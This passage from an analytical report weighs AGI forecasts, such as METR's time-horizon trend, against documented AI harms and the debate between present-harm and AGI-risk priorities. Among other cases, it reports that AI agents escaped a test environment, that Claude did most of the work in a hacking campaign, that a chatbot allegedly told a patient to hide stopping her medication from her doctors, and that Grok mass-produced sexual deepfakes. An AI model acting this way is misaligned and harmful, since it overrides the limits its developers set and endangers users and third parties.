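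The best score has doubled about four times in 13 months. Such fast progress on varied work with no single right answer counts against Marcus's expectation that success would stay mostly within fields where a computer can check the result. But a client who gave every project to Fable 5.2 would still get worse work than a professional's about 59% of the time. The index also covers only jobs that someone can do remotely from a written brief, such as designing a logo, which doesn't require remembering the client months later.

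### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

The most widely used trend in forecasts of AGI is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, compared AI systems' results on software tasks with the time skilled people needed for the same tasks. For each system they fitted a curve of this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the system's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and k sets how fast P falls as t increases. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is 50%.

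*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, reaching a horizon of H hours would take 3.6 × log₂(H/27) months. The last column of this table instead uses the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

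| Horizon | Doublings needed | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months, or late summer 2027 | 18 months, or spring 2028 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months, or autumn 2028 | 43 months, or mid-2030 |

The dates depend much more on the doubling time than on today's figure of 27 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, such an error would move each date by only about four months. The analyst could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder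 tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

Long tasks are difficult to measure. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test, so few were left to show its limit. The newer test has longer tasks, but adding these gets expensive. To time a month-long task properly, METR would have to pay several skilled people to work on it for a month each.

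A doubling also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Systems therefore crossed that range easily, and the trend overstated their progress. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so the more recent doublings are better evidence, although a 2,000-hour task is far longer than any in the data.

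#### What 50% success leaves out

Few employers would accept work that was wrong half the time, so the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success also matters. METR estimated this at about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly a twelfth of the length at 50% success. If the newest models have the same gap, AI would reach 80% success on month-long tasks in autumn 2028, 13 months after reaching 50%. If the gap has narrowed to fivefold, the delay would be about eight months.

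Errors also compound when nobody checks each step. A project of five tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, has a 33% chance of succeeding overall. At 50% per task, the chance is 3%. A person who reviews each task can raise these odds, but the reviewer's time then limits how much the system can do.

### How much carries over to real work

Most of METR's tasks have a clear goal and a way to score the answer. In 2025 METR found signs that such tasks overstate AI's abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in a trial that included many tasks of that length. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that automatic scoring explains part of the difference. Companies train models by rewarding answers that a program can check, so the models may be best at the tasks that are easiest to test.

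Companies have since begun to publish data on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents, without human help, completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. On METR's tasks, the best public models have about the same success rate on work that takes people 27 hours. The gap is roughly tenfold, equal to about a year of progress at METR's rate, though some of it may reflect differences between models. Success also varied greatly by type of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Both jobs are in the same company's research department, and Brooks has long warned that people expect a machine that does one job well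 to do the neighboring jobs too.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger at higher reliability. At 80% success, he calculates, extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of only 18 months, provided the internal horizon grows as fast as METR's. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Five months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern continues, the forecast dates for AI doing a month or a year of real work will slip much further.

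Naam also lists objections to his own analysis. Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies he studied, and it has published less data. Some of the tasks may also be impossible for anyone. If one real request in ten cannot succeed because the idea behind it is wrong, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if one in four cannot succeed, no agent can reach 80%. METR's tests mostly avoid this problem, so some of the gap could exist even if AI were as good as the company's staff.

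Judgment is even harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that the models struggle with open-ended tasks. But METR rated the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Choosing which experiment to run is a large part of research, so this slow improvement matters as much for an intelligence explosion as the faster improvement in coding.

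#### More code than finished software

People work faster with better models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. AI is well suited to tasks like this one, which have a clear score.

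The benefit looks smaller across the software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. For example, if writing code were 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%, as they did in the study.

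This is strong evidence that today's AI is not doing all of a software company's work, but weaker evidence about when AI will. A system that could also test software and talk to customers would remove the delays that now hold back releases, and output could then rise suddenly. The figures also describe how people used models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Physical work and learning on the job

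None of these results involves a robot. Robots still tend to fail at unfamiliar tasks, and no company has met LeCun's table-and-dishwasher challenge. A trend in software is weak evidence of when one will. Robots could benefit from better AI designers and cheaper simulation, but they still learn from physical trials, which take time and break things. Any forecast of HLMI has to include this work, but a forecast of AGI can omit it if it leaves out physical skill.

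Learning on the job is almost as hard to judge. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can learn a new game within a session, and the adapted setup shows that better memory helps a great deal, but a job lasts much longer. A new nurse spends months learning which doctors prefer a phone call and which patients play down their pain, and most of this is never written down. Sutton doubts that a model with fixed weights can learn such things, and testing that would require comparing a model with a human recruit over several months.

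Brooks claimed in November that current methods may reach a limit at some unknown time. Further successes can't refute this, because the limit could still lie ahead. For the same reason, the claim can't help a forecaster choose between 2030 and 2060.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Brockman and Huang declared in September that AGI was here without giving a test for it, but there is a reasonable case for their view. No person can do every job, yet people still count as generally intelligent. GPT-6 Astra can discuss law and medicine, write software and learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. Someone who heard this description in 2015 might well have called the system AGI.

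The case for calling Astra AGI fails under most of the written definitions. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that Astra's results on the games do not settle whether it meets the economic standard in OpenAI's charter, and that OpenAI reported no result for the model on GDPval, a test based on professional work. The Remote Labor Index offers more direct evidence, and Astra's 21% on it is far short of the "most economically valuable work" that the charter requires. A system that cannot store long-term memories can score at most 90% on the well-educated-adult test. Even ARC Prize's own definition covers every skill a person can acquire, but its games test only a few. Astra more plausibly meets Legg's definition of minimal AGI, which requires only the kinds of thinking that people can typically do, but memory may rule it out there as well.

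If Huang is right, the phrase "before AGI" refers to a period that ended in September 2026. Suppose a chatbot released that spring gives one patient a fatal dose in August and another in October. Only the first death would count as harm before AGI, although the same system caused both. That distinction would not help governments. Anyone who makes the harm argument can avoid this problem by naming the ability a system lacks, such as learning a new job, instead of using the label "AGI".

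If the claim is right, Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Legg's median of 2028 were both too late, and AGI arrived without mass unemployment or an obvious jump in economic growth. Most people who forecast AGI expect it to change the world far more, so they would need another name for the event they are worried about.

### Which skeptical claims survive

The results up to December 2026 refute the strongest versions of several claims, while narrower versions often survive.

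| Skeptical claim | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot produce new mathematics | Refuted | Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and other open problems |
| AI fails at problems unlike its training data | Refuted for simple games, open for messier problems | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Systems built on language models cannot form a world model | Refuted for small symbolic worlds, stands for the physical world | Astra's written rules; robots' failures at unfamiliar tasks |
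| AI is not reliable enough for open-ended work | Stands, but is weakening | OpenAI's internal tasks; the rise in the Remote Labor Index |
| Skill at one task says little about the next | Stands | 79% and 25% success on two kinds of work at OpenAI |
| A model with fixed weights cannot learn a job as a person does | Untested | No six-month comparison with a human recruit |
| AI cannot plan and carry out years of research alone | Untested | Alpöge guided the Riemann work for months |

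Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage will test several of these claims together. To win, Brundage needs AI to have done eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. In September, Marcus knew of no AI system that had done any of them.

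## The record of harm from AI systems so far

The claim that serious harm can come before AGI can already be checked against actual events, because AI is widely used. For each event, the evidence has to show what happened, what the AI contributed and how bad the result was.

Serious harm can mean a single ruined life, while catastrophic harm is more than a society can absorb and repair. Between the two, harm is large-scale if society can recover from it but it kills at least a hundred people, seriously hurts thousands, or disables a service that a whole country needs. These thresholds are rough, but some line is needed to distinguish one wrongful arrest from a month without hospitals.

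### Why incident counts do not give a rate

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor, which counted 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. At that pace it would count about 3,900 a year, roughly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025.

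The difference comes largely from how the two projects work. Human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database, which makes its entries more reliable but slow to appear. The database also depends heavily on English-language media and prominent events. The OECD uses software that searches the news in many languages.

Reported AI incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows how many harmful events occurred or how many times people used AI, so the rate of harm per use can't be calculated. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, reported incidents per use fell. The number of reports also depends on how interested journalists are in AI, and many victims never learn that an AI system was involved.

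The number of entries in the AI Incident Database differs from the number of victims, because one entry can cover several people. One entry covers at least eight people whom police wrongly arrested after face-recognition matches, while another covers only one woman.

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where a comparison is possible, because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes and the companies know how far their cars have driven. Stanford HAI notes that monthly crash reports rose from between 10 and 25 in the early 2020s to more than 80 in many months of late 2024 and 2025. But Waymo calculated that human drivers covering the same miles in the same areas as its cars would have had 198 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while its cars had eight. If Waymo's own figures are right, its cars prevented many injuries even as reported incidents rose.

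The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that general-purpose AI systems "are already causing real-world harm" (quoted in ASIS International, 2026). But systematic data on the frequency and severity of harm remain limited for the vast majority of risks, according to Computer Weekly's account of the report, so for now well-documented cases are more informative than totals.

### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

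In June 2021 Kimberlee Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards who checked her identification found warrants for her arrest in Maryland, a state she had never visited, and detained her. She spent six months in jail and lost her job.

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe how this happened. Someone had impersonated customers at several Maryland banks and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image to an email list of police and private investigators. A person on the list ran it through face-recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The detectives compared the photographs by eye and thought the two women looked alike, but did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland. Prosecutors eventually dropped all the charges.

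Yu and Wessler name 14 people, including Williams, whom US police wrongly arrested after false matches between 2019 and 2025. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gives 15 known cases as of June 2026, and FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives at least nine as of March. All of these figures are minimums, since police do not always disclose that they used the software. In Williams's case, they did not tell the court that issued the warrant. The list of 14 also omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 after a false match.

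#### How a false match spreads

Face-recognition software searches a collection of photographs for the faces most similar to a suspect's. If the culprit's photograph is not in the collection, the best match is an innocent person who looks like the culprit. The software gave Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, a similarity score of 93%, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The score measures how alike two faces look, not the probability of guilt. If a program wrongly gives such a score to one face in a million, a search of ten million photographs will produce about ten innocent matches. Even if the culprit is also in the collection, each match has about a one in eleven chance of being the right person.

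A false match can also distort the evidence that police use to check it. They often put the matched person's photograph in a lineup with people who look less like the suspect, and the witness naturally chooses the lookalike. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to such lineups. In Dillon's case, a restaurant employee picked him out, but the software had already chosen him because he resembled the suspect, so the employee's choice was not independent evidence. Police had also heard at the restaurant that the suspect was a regular customer, while Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.

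#### Whether to blame the software or the police

FAS attributes these errors as much to people as to machines. Williams would have stayed free if the software had not produced her name, or if a detective had checked where she was at the time. Both failures were necessary, so it makes little sense to assign half the blame to each. It is more useful to ask whether the harm would have happened without the AI. In Williams's case it almost certainly would not have, since no other evidence connected a woman in Oklahoma with the Maryland banks.

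By that standard, AI played a substantial part even though the police broke well-known rules. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's lawsuit continue and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

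The evidence that face recognition has led to wrongful arrests is strong, because many of the people arrested had alibis or had their charges dropped. The harm to each person can be severe. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026). According to the ACLU, a North Carolina man lost his job, his home and custody of his children during three months in jail. Witnesses misidentified suspects long before face recognition existed, and better software may prevent some of those mistakes. Nobody has the data to show whether face recognition has increased or reduced the total number of wrongful arrests.

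### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026).

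Most of the other lawsuits over deaths concern suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. That November, the Associated Press reported seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, filed three more in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued the company in the same week, though their complaints cover a variety of alleged violations.

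A legal complaint gives only one side's account. In the Raine case, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), the law is still unsettled on whether the company can be held responsible.

#### What would have happened without the chatbot

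These cases are unusually well documented because the conversations are often preserved word for word. A court can therefore establish what the chatbot wrote much more easily than what the person would have done without it.

The number of lawsuits does not show whether chatbots contribute to suicides. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If they were typical of the world's population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some would have talked to it beforehand. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

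For the same reason, the small number of lawsuits is not reassuring. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year, and nobody could pick these out from the other 72,000. Nobody would notice a 1% reduction either, though it would save about 720 lives a year.

Epidemiologists use a measure called the attributable fraction for problems like this:

attributable fraction = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁

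where R₁ is the risk among people exposed to something and R₀ is what their risk would have been without it. Suppose that 2% of patients would stop taking a drug on their own, but 10% do so when a chatbot offers them a plan. The fraction is then (10 − 2) / 10, or 80%, so the chatbot would be responsible for about four in five of the resulting injuries. For a 1% increase in the risk of suicide, the fraction would be only about 1%. Researchers do not yet have reliable values of R₀ and R₁ for today's chatbots.

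Whether AI caused the harm is easier to assess in a case like Wan's than in most of the suicide cases, because doctors know that suddenly stopping seizure medicine can be dangerous. If the conversations match the complaint, the remaining question is whether she would have stopped taking it anyway. The harm in all these cases is as serious as harm to one person can be. The evidence that AI caused it ranges from plausible to strong, but courts have not yet tested most of it.

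### Wrong information about voting

Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, researchers asked seven AI products common questions from voters. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026).

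OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had found comparable results on the ordinary website (McQue 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR).

A separate test found a similar error rate, although its headline figure was twice as high. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29% of answers were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Most of these were only incomplete or unclear, while 12% of all answers were outdated or inaccurate (6% each). Two answers from one model, Muse Spark, gave the wrong election date. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* points out that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious mistakes earlier models made.

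The tests show that chatbots gave wrong answers, but not that anyone lost their chance to vote as a result. Showing that would require knowing how many people asked a chatbot, believed the wrong answer and did not see the right information elsewhere, such as in a letter from the election office. Search engines and friends also get deadlines wrong. Wrong answers from chatbots could do serious harm, particularly in a close election, but nobody has yet documented it.

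### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording that AI has made or altered. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make deepfakes that undressed people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 of the images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in that time, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

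The estimate counts pictures of people in swimwear as well as more explicit ones, and the group did not establish how many showed real people who had not consented. But if only one image in a hundred did, and each victim appeared in five of those images, one product would still have harmed 6,000 people in less than two weeks.

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but it is unlikely to account for a more than 260-fold rise.

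AI's contribution is clearer here than in almost any other kind of harm. People could fake such photographs by hand years ago, but it took hours and few who wanted one had the skill, whereas a chatbot makes one in seconds for anyone who asks.

#### How much fraud is due to AI

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake of the company's finance chief or another colleague. Without AI, the criminals could have sent a false email but could hardly have imitated several colleagues on video, so the fraud would very probably have failed.

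AI played a smaller or less certain part in many other frauds. Stanford HAI describes criminals in China who used AI-generated clips of the actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. Some fans sent money, and one nearly divorced her husband. Fraudsters posed as celebrities in letters and emails long before this, but video of the actor probably convinced people who would have doubted a letter. After the US retailer Joann filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, criminals set up copies of its website to steal card details. Security experts said that AI can clone a site in minutes, but that does not prove it built any of these copies.

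AI fraud has certainly done serious harm to individuals and companies, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its total cost. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI. That figure includes much that has nothing to do with AI and leaves out losses that victims never reported. People defrauded by email usually cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote the messages.

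### Hacking, and software flaws that AI found

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to run a hacking campaign. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

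Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see how the attackers used its product. The company had an interest in presenting the episode as a warning, but also a reason to keep it quiet, since its own model had helped the attackers. It did not name the victims or estimate the damage, and outside security researchers complained that it had published too few technical details for them to check its account. State hackers had broken into similar organizations for decades, and the AI probably helped mainly by letting a few people attack many targets at once.

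OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of a test environment and reached outside systems. The company's admission is good evidence that agents can exceed the limits their developers set.

AI also helps defenders. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that criminals with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. Organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left open, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

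This episode was a good test of the fear that AI gives attackers an immediate advantage, since the flaws were widespread and publicly known. The worst did not happen in the first few days. One reason may be that the alarm made owners act quickly, which they might not do after repeated warnings. AI can also cause disruption without an attack, as it did here when organizations had to interrupt their services to protect them.

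### The strike on a school in Minab

The deadliest event in which AI may have played a part was a strike that hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. It happened during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir system that analyzes intelligence and helps officers select targets. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

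In November, Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

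The deaths are certain, but how much AI contributed to them is unclear because key facts remain secret. If an old record listed the building as a military site, officers working without AI might have made the same mistake. Militaries in many earlier wars bombed schools and hospitals because of bad information. If AI proposed the target and officers approved it because they trusted the system, AI was a much more direct cause.

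The speed of target selection is another possible cause. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at the same time, so each had longer than that, but a military that chooses targets several times faster without adding people to check them has less time to check each one. AI could then have contributed to the deaths even if its output contained no error, much as Norbert Wiener feared in 1960. An investigation could test this by finding out how long someone examined the school's record and whether the warnings reached that person in time.

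On the public evidence, it is plausible that AI played a substantial part, but not established.

### A trial of AI help with laboratory biology

Fears about engineered viruses rest partly on AI models' high scores in written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. In summer 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked without human guidance and had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus.

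| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to complete the core tasks. They greatly overestimated how much AI would help people with physical work, although the same kinds of forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

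The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. There were only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A moderate benefit is therefore quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely.

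Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But the models it tested are now more than a year old, and the participants were beginners. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial provides little evidence about what a trained biologist with bad intentions could do with the models of late 2026, which is the danger many of the warnings describe.

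### How severe the harm has been

| Kind of harm | Evidence that AI played a substantial part | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests | Strong | Serious |
| Deaths after chatbot conversations | Plausible to strong in individual cases, mostly untested in court | Serious, if the allegations are right |
| Wrong voting information | Strong for the errors, none for lost votes | Not established |
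| Sexual deepfakes | Strong | Large-scale |
| Fraud | Strong in some cases, unknown for the total | Serious, probably large-scale |
| Chinese hacking campaign | Mostly one company's account | Unknown |
| Minab school strike | Disputed | Large-scale, if AI's part was substantial |

AI that falls short of AGI has already done people serious harm. The arrests alone show this, because they ruined lives and would not have happened without software that could only compare faces. Most of the cases also happened before September 2026, so they would count as harm before AGI even if Jensen Huang was right that AGI arrived that month.

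Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example of large-scale harm. They have probably harmed more than a few thousand people, even though three million images may not mean three million injuries and many of the people in them may never know. The total would be lower only if the available counts greatly overstated the number of real victims. Fraud is so widespread that AI would have harmed as many people this way if it were responsible for even a small part of it, which is likely but has not been measured.

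No AI system has caused a catastrophe. No society has lost essential services beyond repair because of AI, nobody has traced a pandemic to it, and no operator has permanently lost the ability to switch off a system. The largest harms on record come from many separate uses of AI or from decisions in war, and the affected institutions still function. This record is some evidence against claims that catastrophe was imminent in 2023 or 2024. It is much weaker evidence about 2028, because models that can do a day's hacking or research on their own have been in use for only a short time.

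## Whether attention should go to present harm or to AGI

AI has already done people serious harm, and many researchers expect AGI to do far more. Legislatures, foundations and newspapers have limited time and money, so people disagree about which problem they should spend them on. The linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini want attention to go to the people AI is already harming. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others want governments to start preparing for AGI now.

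### The case for putting present harm first

Bender and Hanna argued in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2023) that attention should go to the harm AI already does. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They wrote that company executives were warning of extinction and making "toothless" voluntary promises to President Biden, which drew regulators toward imaginary dangers.

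The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, adds that the promise of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about today's systems. If a machine that can solve any problem is coming soon, every other aim seems less urgent. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate harm from data centers. He argued that people will not cooperate to stop climate change anyway and that AGI has the best chance of solving it.

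Gebru gives the most concrete account of lost funding in a February 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute. After Meta announced one model that could translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told small companies building tools for African languages to close, saying Meta had solved the problem. The account comes from the companies themselves, and the product that deterred investors was a translation model, not AGI. It is therefore stronger evidence that specialized models lose funding because of large general-purpose models than that they lose it because of talk of AGI.

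The critics also care about who is held responsible for harm. In Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a podcast episode about Senator Bernie Sanders's warnings of extinction, guest Nathalie Maréchal compares AI with nuclear weapons. She argues that everyone who discusses nuclear weapons understands that people decide whether to build and use them, but that talk of a machine that takes over the world leaves out the people who build it, deploy it and profit from it. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors answered a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wrote that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations" and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and working conditions.

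Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, says the "x-risk" that concerns her is the risk of being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She has also pointed to a case where public pressure over a present harm worked, when Facebook deleted a billion face records around the time it paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit.

### The case for preparing for AGI

Brauner and Chan replied to the critics in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in 2023. They had helped to write a one-sentence statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They accept that present harms are severe, citing the Dutch tax authority, which used AI risk profiles to accuse tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. But they expect future systems to control much of the economy and the armed forces, where the same kinds of failure would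 do far more damage. They argue that even 20 years is little time to build the international institutions needed to prevent that damage. They take climate policy as their model, since governments deal with today's floods and also try to limit warming decades from now.

They also think that present and future harms have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to make an AI system do exactly what its designers intend. For example, a US health system used a program to direct care to the patients who needed it most, with past spending as the measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the program underestimated how ill they were. A much more powerful system with a badly chosen goal could cause similar harm on a larger scale. Another cause is competition, which rewards companies for releasing products before testing them properly.

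This argument applies to some present harms much better than others. Grok did what its users asked when it undressed strangers in images, and the software that identified Kimberlee Williams was only supposed to find similar faces. A perfect method for making AI follow its users' intentions would not have helped Williams or the people in those images.

Brauner and Chan answer the charge that the extinction warnings serve the companies by saying that most people who signed the statement were academics. That is a good answer about motives, but sincere warnings from professors could still help companies attract investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) therefore considers the supposed effects one at a time. One claim is that talk of extinction increased investment. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success brought in the money and the money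 made people more worried. The dates fit, since the statement came six months after ChatGPT.

Each side also claims that its priorities would help with the other's problem. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today could make other global catastrophes more likely, so people who fear extinction have reason to care about that damage. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a flawed, fairly stupid system connected to nuclear weapons is more likely to kill millions than a superintelligent one, so work on today's flaws also reduces the larger danger.

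### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

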